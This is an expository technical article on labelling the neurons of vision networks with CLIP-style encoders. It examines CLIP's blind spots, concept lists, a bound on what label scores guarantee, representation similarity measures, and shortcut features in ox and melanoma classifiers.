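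The target network could plausibly use players' dark skin as a shortcut for recognising steel drums, which would be a fairness problem. The pixels can't establish that a player is "Afro-American", so that part of the label must come from the concept list and the labeller's associations. Even "dark skin" needs testing, because the neuron might respond to bright costumes, outdoor performances or the way players hold their arms.

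In the audit, Dreyer and colleagues found that the network used spurious or background features in all 26 further classes. For example, snow contributed to "shovel" and a child to "screwdriver". But the audit used MobileCLIP's scores to determine which neurons counted as valid, so a neuron for the shape of a shovel's blade could look like a background feature if its crops often contained snow.

#### The test on generated images

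To test whether the cues affect the classifier, Dreyer and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, without an ox. They compared the network's "ox" output on these pictures with its output on real photographs of oxen. For each single cue, the AUC was above 0.98, so if one real photograph were paired with one generated picture, the real ox would get the higher output more than 98% of the time. For pictures that combined all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" in its top five classes for more than half of these pictures.

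With 1,000 classes, a given class would be in the top five by chance only 0.5% of the time. The result is good evidence that the target network uses something other than the animal to recognise oxen, and it doesn't depend on MobileCLIP's scores. Single cues may still have an effect despite their high AUC, because a palm tree could raise the "ox" output considerably and still leave it well below the output for a real ox.

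The test can't show that the neurons have the right names, because it measures the final output, not their activations. It also doesn't isolate the property each neuron is named for. Stable Diffusion, like CLIP, learned from captioned web images, and Girrbach and colleagues found that caption counts predicted the two models' gender associations about equally well. A request for an Indian person pulling a cart may therefore also produce a dirt road, farmland and particular clothes, any of which could raise the "ox" output. To test the name "Indian person", one would have to keep the cart, road and trees the same, change only the person's appearance or clothing, and record neuron 179's activation along with the "ox" output.

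## Checking for blind spots in what the labeller can see or name

A shortcut makes CLIP respond to something irrelevant, but CLIP can also fail to respond to the property that activates a neuron. The labeller then names the neuron after something else in its top images. This can happen because the image encoder gives nearly the same embedding to images that differ in that property, because the text encoder places the right phrase far from the images it describes, or because the concept list doesn't contain that phrase.

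| Where the blind spot is | Typical label | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | The name of a nearby object | A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings can't separate images with the property from images without it |
| Text encoder | A confident wrong name | The classifier separates the images, but the score for the right phrase doesn't |
| Concept list | A broader or related word | The label changes when someone adds the right phrase |

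It's easiest to check the list first, because the classifier needs a few dozen images of each kind.

### Small visual differences

MMVP, a benchmark from 2024, collects pairs of images that people easily tell apart but that CLIP embeds almost identically. Encoders have improved on it since. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's original CLIP models matched both images of a pair to their captions 8.1% of the time, while the largest SigLIP 2 model tested did so 31.1% of the time. Random scoring would succeed 16.7% of the time.

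The two images in an MMVP pair usually show different scenes, so an encoder can match them to their captions without detecting the intended difference. Delisle and Perona therefore generated 80 scenes and made about 22 edited copies of each. Each copy changes one thing, such as the colour of a tin, and alters 8% of the pixels on average. The encoder scores both images in a pair against both captions and passes if the two right pairings score higher than the two wrong ones. None of the 22 encoders did better than random scores overall.

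| What the edit changes | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP 2 (largest) | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of one object | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Pattern | 6.3% | 23.8% | 29.4% |
| Material | 1.7% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Which object it is | 5.9% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| Action | 7.9% | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Position | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Colours swapped between two objects | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
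| All 16 kinds of edit | 4.4% | 13.9% | 13.7% |

DreamLIP was trained on detailed captions written by a model, which may explain why it does best on colour. Number and position remain almost unsolved for all three encoders.

But a pass rate near zero doesn't prove that the information is missing, because an encoder also fails if it scores the same caption higher for both images. On a different set of photographs, Delisle and Perona found that when CLIP had to pick between "on" and "under", it picked the right word for 92.2% of the "on" pictures but only 22.3% of the "under" pictures.

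Whether such a preference spoils a neuron's name depends on the labelling procedure. Suppose a neuron responds to cups under tables. For a cup under a table, CLIP gives "under" 0.28 and "on" 0.29. For a cup on a table, it gives "under" 0.27 and "on" 0.30. Averaging over the top images names the neuron "on", because 0.29 is higher than 0.28. Covariance names it "under", because the score for "under" rises with the activation while the score for "on" falls. In general, if a neuron responds to image 1 and not to image 2, covariance favours phrase 1 over phrase 2 whenever

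$$(I_1-I_2)\cdot(T_1-T_2)>0$$

where $I$ and $T$ are the image and text embeddings. A fixed preference for one phrase cancels out. But this only helps if the probe set contains both kinds of image, and other differences between photographs can easily outweigh a change of 0.01.

#### White, grey and black

Arias and colleagues found that CLIP has a blind spot for white, grey and black. They made 440,000 images of a single shape on a plain background and had CLIP complete sentences such as "The color of the object is …". When a white, grey or black shape stood on a coloured background, CLIP gave the shape's colour in 0.15% of cases and the background's colour in 99.83%. When they asked for the colour of a white, grey or black background behind a coloured shape, CLIP was right in 5.5% of cases.

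CLIP can apply these words correctly to some extent. When neither the shape nor the background had a hue, it gave the shape's colour in 73.7% of cases and the background's in 70.9%. It also usually distinguished the shape from the background, since it was right in 83.4% and 81.3% of cases when both had a hue. The problem arises when the part in question has no hue but the other part does.

This could help explain why CLIP-Dissect missed the neuron that activates on white backgrounds. If the neuron's top images show colourful objects on white, CLIP may score "white" too low for those images. This is an inference, because Arias and colleagues tested plain drawings and asked only for colours, whereas CLIP-Dissect compares "white" with thousands of other words.

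### Phrases that the text encoder misplaces

Ambiguous words such as "crane" can cause labelling errors, but a clearer phrase usually fixes them. Problems with word order and negation are harder to fix. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the ARO benchmark in 2023 and used it to show that CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered bag of words.

Swapping the colours of two objects is a good test of whether an encoder can tell which object has which colour, because both captions then contain the same colour words. Of the 22 encoders that Delisle and Perona tested, 21 passed at most 5.8% of these swaps. This shows that the encoders can't reliably match colours to objects. It doesn't establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, because an encoder that prefers one caption for both images would also fail.

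A list of single words avoids this problem, but lists of longer phrases, such as those language models write for some labelling methods, can have it. Extra context also reduces the influence of the important word. The largest SigLIP 2 model passed 14.6% of CompoSET's tests with short captions and 12.4% with long ones. Candidate phrases should therefore be short and differ in one respect at a time.

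#### Negation

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave encoders an image and four captions that differed in what they affirmed or denied. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption affirmed something, but only 3% of the time when it denied something. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP did worse because many wrong captions denied an object that was in the picture. "This image does not include a dog" still contains "dog", which matches a photograph of a dog.

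Larger models and SigLIP did no better. SigLIP 2 hasn't fixed the problem either. In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured 23.9% for the largest version of SigLIP 2 on similar questions about everyday photographs.

They explain the failure with a simplified model in which each concept has its own direction in the embedding space. Take the phrase "a car but no traffic light" and two images of cars that differ only in whether there is a traffic light. Let $\alpha>0$ be how far the traffic light moves the image's embedding along the "traffic light" direction, and let $\beta$ be the phrase's component in that direction. Then

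$$s(\text{without light})-s(\text{with light})=-\alpha\beta$$

The image without the traffic light scores higher only if $\beta$ is negative. But the images that match the phrase contain no traffic light, so $\beta$ has no effect on how well they match. Training the text encoder to pull the phrase towards matching images therefore does not push $\beta$ below zero.

This leaves out the other half of contrastive training, which pushes mismatched pairs apart and could make $\beta$ negative. Kim and colleagues argue that pushing pairs apart would mostly teach the encoder a general response to "without", whatever word follows, but their argument assumes that a phrase's embedding is the sum of its words' embeddings. Another likely cause is that few training captions contain a negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) puts the share at 0.7% or less.

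The text encoder does keep some information about negation, though. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a direction for negation in CLIP's embeddings and uses it to steer CLIP's answers. Retraining has brought modest gains. In *HANCLIP* (2026), it raised three encoders' scores on questions with negation from 26–35% to 36–41%.

Kim and colleagues got better results without retraining. They remove the negated concept from the text embedding, score that concept separately against the image, and subtract a penalty when it seems to be present. This raised the largest SigLIP 2 model from 23.9% to 81.0%. The phrase "a road without cars" would probably score highest on roads full of cars, so someone who suspects that a neuron responds to empty roads can similarly score "road" and "car" separately and check whether the neuron activates strongly when the first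 score is high and the second is low.

### Words missing from the list

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the concept list affects the labels given to real neurons. They labelled a classifier's final-layer neurons, whose true names are known, and used a separate sentence encoder to score how similar each label was to the true name, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. The neurons, the probe images and CLIP stayed the same, so the list caused the difference. Lists for hidden neurons can't be that good, because nobody knows the right names in advance.

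A list can also contain phrases that can't be verified from an image. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in lists that language models had written for recognising birds. CLIP gives every phrase a score, so a neuron that responds to a crow's beak could be labelled with the bird's voice. It is better to delete such phrases before labelling.

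Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives a neuron too high-level a name, as when it labelled a stripe detector "zebra". The concept list included "stripes", and other neurons received that name, so a missing word doesn't always explain the error. CLIP-Dissect also labelled four neurons in an early layer of ResNet-50 "snorkeling". Hernandez and colleagues' method, which was trained on human descriptions, described three of the four as responding to green or to blue and green objects. A colour is more plausible for a neuron in an early layer. The "snorkeling" labels may come from CLIP's strong association between blue-green pictures and snorkelling, or from top images that mostly show water.

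### CLIP compared with human annotators

Debole and colleagues tested how well three models could replace human annotators on drawings of coloured 3D objects, photographs of celebrities' faces and photographs of birds. *Precision* is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over all concepts.

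| Annotator | 3D objects (42 concepts) | Faces (39 concepts) | Birds (112 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

LLaVA is a generative model that answers questions about images. Its prompt included the image's class, which for the birds is the species, so its results on the birds are probably too favourable. CLIP also had an advantage, because Debole and colleagues fitted a small classifier for each concept to turn its output into a yes or no answer. Someone labelling neurons without annotations couldn't fit these classifiers.

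They suggest that results differ between datasets because a model does better on concepts whose descriptions resemble its training text, and on images that resemble its training images. The second reason could explain the poor results on the drawings, since the training data for all three models must have included plenty of colours and shapes. But they didn't test either idea, and neither readily explains why Grounding DINO is excellent on birds and mediocre on faces, or why CLIP does no better on birds than on faces.

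Another possible explanation for CLIP's results on the drawings is that it recognises the colours but can't tell which part of the scene has which. Each scene has a coloured floor, wall and object, with ten possible colours for each, and the annotator must match the colours to the parts. An encoder that recognised all three colours but assigned them at random would be right about 40% of the time. If it also guessed the object's size and shape, its average over the 42 concepts would be 0.33, very close to CLIP's results. The match could be a coincidence, because Arias and colleagues found that CLIP could usually distinguish a shape's colour from its background's. Separate results for colour, size and shape would help test this explanation.

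These figures show that a labeller's quality in one domain is a poor predictor of its quality in another. A few hundred annotated images from the target network's own domain are therefore a better test of the labeller than a general benchmark. The figures can't be converted into a share of wrong neuron names, because that share also depends on whether the labeller's errors vary with the neuron's activation.

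### A finding about layers that depends on CLIP's labels

A blind spot can also distort conclusions drawn from thousands of labels. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in all 12 layers of four vision transformers, and found that early layers mostly represent colours and textures, while later layers represent more objects and animals and a larger number of concepts.

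They kept a label only if its similarity score was above the average for its layer. In the transformer trained on image categories, an average of 317 of the 768 neurons in each layer (41%) passed, or about 3,800 of the model's 9,216 labelled neurons. For the other three transformers, the share was between 40% and 43%.

An average splits most sets of scores near the middle, so these shares would hardly change if all the labels in a layer became worse. The similar numbers therefore can't show that labels in early layers are no less reliable, though Dorszewski and colleagues cite them as evidence of this. They also report that using a fixed threshold leaves the results for the categories unchanged, which is more reassuring.

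The count of different concepts depends heavily on the labeller. The labels that passed included 45 colour words and 449 words for objects and machines. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons were labelled "green". These neurons may all do the same thing, or may respond to different shades, edges or positions that CLIP and a list of single words can't distinguish. Some of the growth in the count could therefore come from English having more nouns than colour words.

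The trend from simple to complex features has support that doesn't depend on CLIP. Dorszewski and colleagues also scored each neuron's top five images with a network trained on human ratings of visual complexity. The images became more complex in later layers, apart from a dip in one model. Earlier work on convolutional networks, including *Network Dissection* with its human annotations, found a similar order. The trend is fairly secure, but the exact share of each category and the number of concepts could change with another labeller. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis with a different encoder, which would be an easy way to check.

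### Refusing to label, or using a specialised encoder

A threshold on the similarity score removes some bad labels. To choose one, Oikarinen and Weng asked two people whether the labels of 500 random neurons fitted each neuron's ten top images, counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The labels averaged 0.655. They set the threshold at 0.16, the lowest value at which the remaining labels averaged at least 0.75. This threshold kept the labels of 69.7% of the neurons in one network and 77.8% in another.

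The threshold also rejected many reasonable labels. The rejected labels still averaged 0.53, the same as if about half had fitted well and half not at all. Some wrong labels can also get through, because the raters only judged whether a label fitted the top images. A water neuron labelled "boat" would pass if its top images showed harbours. The 0.16 threshold can't simply be reused with a different concept list or probe set, since scores depend on both.

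Oikarinen and Weng describe the neurons below the threshold as having no simple explanation, but a low score can also mean that CLIP has a blind spot or that the list lacks the right word. Some of these neurons do lack a simple explanation, such as one labelled "music" in which human annotators couldn't find a clear pattern either. But the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied by hand have a clear function, and a list of common words has no entry for a curve at a particular angle. A missing label is not evidence that a neuron has no clear function, so a report on a network should list such neurons as "not labelled" rather than "uninterpretable".

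Oikarinen and Weng say their method works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and that it may fail on networks for specialised tasks such as classifying astronomical images. For such networks, they suggest replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the domain.

An encoder trained for the field is an option only if one exists, and it can still have the general weaknesses of contrastive encoders. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical encoders on chest X-rays. When the choice was changed from one between two conditions to one between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity", accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. Training on medical images and reports had not taught these encoders to handle negation.

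Specialisation may also create new blind spots. An encoder for skin images, such as WhyLesion-CLIP, should handle the terms for moles better than CLIP does, but it may represent rulers, ink marks or hospital equipment poorly. An auditor looking for irrelevant cues needs names for those things. It is therefore safer to label each neuron with both the specialised encoder and a general one, and to have a person inspect the neurons where the two disagree.

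## Interpreting agreement as shared features or shared correlations

A labeller and a target network can agree because of a *shared feature* or only a *shared correlation*. With a shared feature, both respond to the same property of the image, even when the things that usually appear with it are absent. With a shared correlation, they respond to different properties that happen to occur together in the probe set. For example, if every snowy picture in the probe set contains a polar bear, the activations of a neuron that responds to snow will closely match CLIP's scores for "polar bear". A photograph of an empty ski slope could reveal the difference, because the neuron should respond to it while CLIP's "polar bear" score should be low.

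People can measure agreement by checking whether a neuron's activation and CLIP's score for a word rise and fall together (a high label score), whether a linear map from the target network's features to CLIP's embeddings fits well, or whether several labellers choose the same word. Each measurement uses a fixed collection of images, so it is evidence of agreement only on images like those.

### How much a high label score guarantees

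Let $r_1$ be the correlation between the labeller's score $s$ and the true concept $c$ on the probe set, and $r_2$ the correlation between the labeller's score and the neuron's activation $f$. An auditor wants to know $\rho$, the correlation between the neuron and the concept, which can be low even when $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both fairly high.

To find out how low it can be, rescale all three quantities to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then split the concept and the activation into a part that follows the score and a remainder:

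$$c=r_1s+\sqrt{1-r_1^2}\;u,\qquad f=r_2s+\sqrt{1-r_2^2}\;v$$

The remainders $u$ and $v$ have variance 1 and no correlation with $s$. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over the images gives

$$\rho=r_1r_2+\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\;\mathrm{corr}(u,v)$$

Neither $r_1$ nor $r_2$ limits the correlation between the remainders, which can be as low as −1. Therefore

$$\rho\ge r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

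If both correlations are 0.8, the neuron's correlation with the concept is at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If both are 0.7, the lower bound is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the neuron may be uncorrelated with the concept.

For positive $r_1$ and $r_2$, the bound is above zero when $r_1^2r_2^2>(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)$, which simplifies to

$$r_1^2+r_2^2>1$$

This is because a squared correlation is a share of variance. If the neuron and the concept were uncorrelated, they would account for separate parts of the variance in the labeller's score, and those parts can't add up to more than the whole.

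As a borderline case, suppose dogs appear in half of the images and grass in half, independently of each other, and CLIP's score for "dog" rises by one unit if an image contains a dog and by one unit if it contains grass. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 both with the presence of dogs and with a neuron that responds only to grass. The labeller detects dogs fairly well and its score matches the neuron fairly well, but the neuron's correlation with dogs is zero.

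CLIP's correlation with the true labels can easily be below 0.7. For a concept present in a tenth of the images, its average precision and recall on Debole and colleagues' bird photographs correspond to a correlation of about 0.5. The neuron's correlation with CLIP's answers would then have to be 0.87 or more for the bound to be above zero.

The bound describes the worst case. If the remainders are unrelated, $\rho$ equals $r_1r_2$, or 0.49 when both correlations are 0.7. A labeller that systematically overrates the concept on images that activate the neuron makes the correlation between the remainders negative, which lowers $\rho$ below $r_1r_2$.

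#### Several labellers choosing one word

A vote among labellers helps only as far as their errors differ. Suppose five labellers each give scores that correlate at 0.7 with the concept, and each score is the true value plus an error unrelated to that value. If the five errors are independent, the average of the scores correlates at 0.91 with the concept. If the errors correlate at 0.8 with one another, the average reaches only 0.73, hardly better than a single labeller.

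Labellers from different organisations can share errors because they were trained on similar web captions or on data that a CLIP model had filtered. Five such encoders may therefore all produce the label "polar bear" by relying on the snow.

### What a good linear map proves

Moayeri and colleagues give the most direct evidence that CLIP and other networks have much in common. They fitted their affine maps on ImageNet's training images and evaluated them on its test images using two measures. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one network's features that the map predicts from the other's. *Retained accuracy* is the accuracy of one network's classifier on features mapped from the other network, divided by its accuracy on its own network's features.

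Networks with very different designs and training mapped well into CLIP's space. With mapped features, ordinary classifiers could sort images into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, and still did well on images unlike ImageNet's. Moayeri and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, turning the vectors that three classifiers use for their categories into captions. People judged that the captions described the right category in over 92% of cases. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that diverse models represent images fairly similarly.

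The maps from CLIP to other networks retained less accuracy. The researchers attribute this mainly to CLIP's shorter embeddings, which give the regression fewer inputs. Whatever the reason, a good map in one direction doesn't mean the two networks contain the same information.

A good fit on held-out images does not rule out shared correlations either. Testing on new images protects against a map that has memorised its training images, but in ImageNet, polar bears stand on snow in both the training and held-out images. In an extreme case, two networks could each output one fixed vector per ImageNet class, with one recognising polar bears by their shape and the other by the snow. If the first network's 1,000 vectors are linearly independent, an affine map can send each of them exactly to its counterpart in the second network, so $R^2$ would be 1 even though the networks rely on different cues.

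Real features vary within a class, so one can test for this problem by subtracting each class's average from both networks' features and calculating $R^2$ on what is left. If most of the fit disappears, the map was mainly matching classes. The results on images unlike ImageNet's are better evidence of shared features, because some features that usually appear together are separated in those images. However, these results don't show what any one neuron responds to.

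### Neurons that recur in several networks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares individual neurons across eight vision networks, including a CLIP model, classifiers, networks trained without labels and image generators. The method correlates the activation maps of two neurons over many images and all positions within each image. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches. With 1,600 generated images, this typically yields about 50 concepts that recur across the networks, such as a person's hand, a fish, an outline or a colour.

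Comparing positions makes agreement stronger evidence than a label score. A dog and the grass under it appear in the same photographs but occupy different regions, so a dog neuron and a grass neuron would have different maps. But properties of the same region remain hard to separate. One recurring concept in the paper looked as if it might be "hat", but when the researchers generated new images to excite the matched neurons, it turned out to be the colour red. Someone naming the neurons from the images on which they agreed could still have chosen the wrong word.

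The generated images also reproduce correlations in the generator's training data. If most oxen in that data appear with carts, the images will tend to show them together. Choosing mutual best matches is another limitation, because two neurons can be each other's best match and still match poorly.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to much larger models, including OpenCLIP. They used 50,000 images from a diffusion model and a stricter rule that accepts only each neuron's best match. Untrained networks produced almost no matches, so the matches come from training, not just from the search procedure.

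The number of matched neurons $R$ grew with the total number of neurons $N$ roughly as

$$R=cN^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

where $c$ depends on the models. If a network becomes ten times larger, it has three to five times as many matched neurons, and their share of the total falls by half or more. Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. In their model, features that do more to reduce the training loss get a neuron nearly to themselves, so they look alike in different networks. Less useful features have to share neurons, and each network mixes them in its own way.

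They tested this explanation by showing a vision-language model the top 20 images for matched and unmatched OpenCLIP neurons. In larger networks, the model classified more of the matched neurons, and fewer of the unmatched ones, as having a single meaning. Because it saw only top images, it could have mistaken something that always appeared alongside a neuron's feature for the feature itself. A test on text avoids this problem. A matched neuron in a language model identified JavaScript almost perfectly in a collection of code that wasn't used for matching, while an unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript did hardly better than chance. This test compared only one neuron of each kind, but it supports the idea that matched neurons remain reliable on new data.

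CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens can name a neuron whether or not CLIP has a matching neuron, so an auditor of a large network should not assume that a named neuron has a match in CLIP. Finding a match would make the label more credible, provided that someone has also checked what the matching neuron responds to.

### Whether representations converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious argument. It suggests that large networks agree because they are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and reports that as vision and language models grow, the distances they assign between the same things become more similar. If the hypothesis is right, CLIP's representation of an image should become a better guide to how any other capable network represents it.

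A statistical model of reality would include the fact that boats usually float on water. Two networks could converge on such a model and still use different parts of a harbour scene to reach the same answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of mind, the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state occurs with two things that always appear together, the co-occurrence can't determine which of them the state represents. The paper argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't solve this problem, so researchers who rely on the evidence for convergence may be mistaking spurious correlation for representation.

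#### Similarity that comes from the images

A common way to compare two networks is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. It builds a table for each network showing how similarly the network represents each pair of images, then measures how well the two tables match. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that CKA can be high for networks that have nothing useful in common. They made two random networks, each by adding large random numbers to the weights of a trained network. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a version retrained on a related task. Images with similar pixels tend to remain similar after almost any first layer, so the pairwise similarities in both random networks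 mostly reflected those of the original images.

To correct for this, they made a third table $K^0$ from the pixels and subtracted as much of it as possible from each network's table $K$:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the multiple of the pixel table that best fits $K$. After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair (0.72 versus 0.43), as one would expect.

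The correction works best in early layers. In a larger test with eight blocks of layers, the corrected CKA separated trained pairs from random ones in the first four blocks but almost never in the last four. Late neurons also pose a different problem, because the correlated features there are objects and scenes, and subtracting pixel similarity can't remove the association between boats and water. For an early neuron labelled "underwater", though, the pixel comparison is well worth making, because the amount of blue in each image may predict the activation just as well as CLIP's score does.

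#### What remains after calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two more reasons for high similarity. Networks with longer feature vectors get higher CKA scores by chance when there are few images. The chance score grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of images. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the highest-scoring pair.

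They corrected for both by shuffling the images of one network and recalculating the final score many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s_{\text{obs}}$ is the score before shuffling and 1 is the highest possible score.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items are close together, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of the hypothesis by Huh and colleagues,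 not a refutation.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. It adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

Networks do agree on which images are nearest neighbours, but this gives little help in naming a neuron. The nearest neighbours of a harbour photograph are other harbour photographs, which share boats, water, masts and sky. Networks can produce the same neighbours even if one detects boats and another detects water. Shuffling can't show whether the agreement comes from shared features or shared correlations, because it breaks both at the same time.

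Shuffling is still useful for neuron labels, because choosing the best of many words inflates a score just as choosing the best pair of layers does. With 1,000 images and 20,000 words whose scores were independent, the best word would have a correlation of about 0.13 with a random neuron. Shuffling a neuron's activations among the images and labelling it again shows how high a meaningless label would score.

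Low similarity isn't conclusive either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that networks that perform the same task can look very different on CKA and related measures, because task-irrelevant parts of their features can dominate the comparison.

### Images on which the networks disagree

If two networks agree on ordinary photographs, one can search for images on which they disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) illustrates why this is necessary with a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to recognise the camera and still agree with people on most photographs from the same source as its training images.

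They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step until one network saw class $a$ and the other saw class $b$. The search maximised the smallest of four numbers:

$$\min\{p_A(a),\,1-p_A(b),\,p_B(b),\,1-p_B(a)\}$$

where $p_A(a)$ is the probability that network $A$ assigns to class $a$. The score is high only if each network is confident of its own answer and rejects the other's. They did this for every pair of nine networks that read handwritten digits, and then asked 30 people to judge 720 of the resulting images. Networks of this kind read ordinary digits almost perfectly. Yet pairs of ordinary classifiers confidently saw different digits in images that looked meaningless to people.

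One way to test a neuron's label, such as "dog", is to search for images that strongly activate the neuron but get a low CLIP score for "dog", and for images that activate it weakly but get a high score. A person then checks whether each image contains a dog. If an image that strongly activates the neuron contains no dog, the label is wrong or incomplete. If it does contain one, CLIP scored the image too low and the label may still be right. Failing to find such images is weak evidence that the neuron and CLIP share a feature, since a better search might have found some.

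In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) took a photograph, recorded a network's activations in one layer, and adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They call the result a *model metamer*. Its activations match the photograph's in that layer and all later ones, so the network classifies both images the same way.

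People sorted metamers from each of ten vision networks into 16 categories. They easily recognised metamers from early layers, but did little better than guess with those from the latest layers. How well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect.

A metamer of a dog photograph activates a "dog" neuron in the layer it was made to match about as strongly as the photograph does, even if people can't see a dog in it and CLIP may not detect one either. The label "dog" would then describe the neuron's behaviour on photographs fairly well, but would poorly describe the full range of images that activate it.

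Both experiments show that agreement on ordinary images doesn't always extend to other images. They are weaker evidence that the agreement on ordinary images comes from shared correlations, because two networks could both respond to the shape of a dog in every real photograph and still react differently to patterned noise. An auditor may not care about that difference. Realistic images with unusual combinations, such as a boat in a car park, are more relevant to whether "boat" is the right name for a neuron.

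### Targets that are also CLIP models

Researchers also use CLIP models to name the neurons of other CLIP models, as Dreyer and colleagues did when they labelled sparse-autoencoder features with MobileCLIP. Because both networks learned to match web images with their captions, the scores may well be higher than for other targets, but that agreement is weaker evidence for the label.

If the neuron matches the labeller perfectly, $r_2=1$ and the correlation bound becomes $\rho=r_1$, so the neuron detects the concept exactly as well as the labeller does. If the labeller's "polar bear" score depends partly on snow, so does the neuron's activation. The labeller's errors carry over to the neuron's label, and they can't be detected from the match alone.

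If the target is an ImageNet classifier, it may rely on different cues from the labeller, which would lower the label score. The score stays high when both networks have learned the same shortcut from captions. It can also stay high when images contain written text, because both networks may respond to the text.

A second CLIP model is therefore a poor check on a label for a neuron in CLIP. Human annotations are better because people don't learn to recognise a bear from how often captions mention snow. Matches with networks trained without captions also provide more independent evidence, though those networks can't supply the label.

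### The melanoma classifier and red skin

Two studies of skin cancer detection show how hard it can be to trace a correlation. Both used ISIC 2019, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. In the SemanticLens study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 classifier to separate melanoma from other lesions, then used WhyLesion-CLIP to name its neurons. Neuron 272 got the name "red skin", and the network relied on it strongly when it chose "other". Two more names referred to a blue plaster and a measuring scale.

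"Red skin" is a plausible name, but the match between the two networks is weak evidence for it. According to *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024), which introduced the skin encoder, the team further trained an OpenCLIP model on 56,590 images from the ISIC archive. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the captions. The team kept these images separate from its test sets, which include two large collections that also form part of ISIC 2019. The labeller's and the target's photographs may therefore differ, but they come from the same archive and share many of the same clinics, cameras and kinds of patient.

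Such common origins can have a large effect. The same paper made a version of the ISIC data in which the diagnosis correlated with the hospital, Barcelona or Vienna, and reversed that correlation in the test set. A large vision transformer scored 99.2% before the reversal and 10.0% after, so it had mostly learned to recognise the hospital. A linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder fell from 100% to 27.1%. If redness in the archive tends to occur with a certain clinic, camera or part of the body, neuron 272 could respond to any of these, and WhyLesion-CLIP could still match it to "red skin".

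#### Adding red to the target's images

Dreyer and colleagues also tested the classifier directly. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer, choosing those whose labels referred to irrelevant features, and then gave test images a reddish tint. The pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by over 20%. Pruning had made the network only slightly less sensitive to the tint, whereas retraining on images with artificial tints, rulers and plasters made it much less sensitive.

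This is better evidence than the match with WhyLesion-CLIP, because the researchers changed the colour and measured the classifier's output directly. Each image kept its original clinic, patient and lesion. The classifier's decision therefore depends on colour, and this conclusion doesn't rely on WhyLesion-CLIP's scores.

The result also shows that the labels were incomplete. Everything that affects the decision passes through that layer, so colour must still have reached the output through the remaining 472 neurons. Either the labeller gave some colour-sensitive neurons other names, or many neurons named for something else also respond a little to colour.

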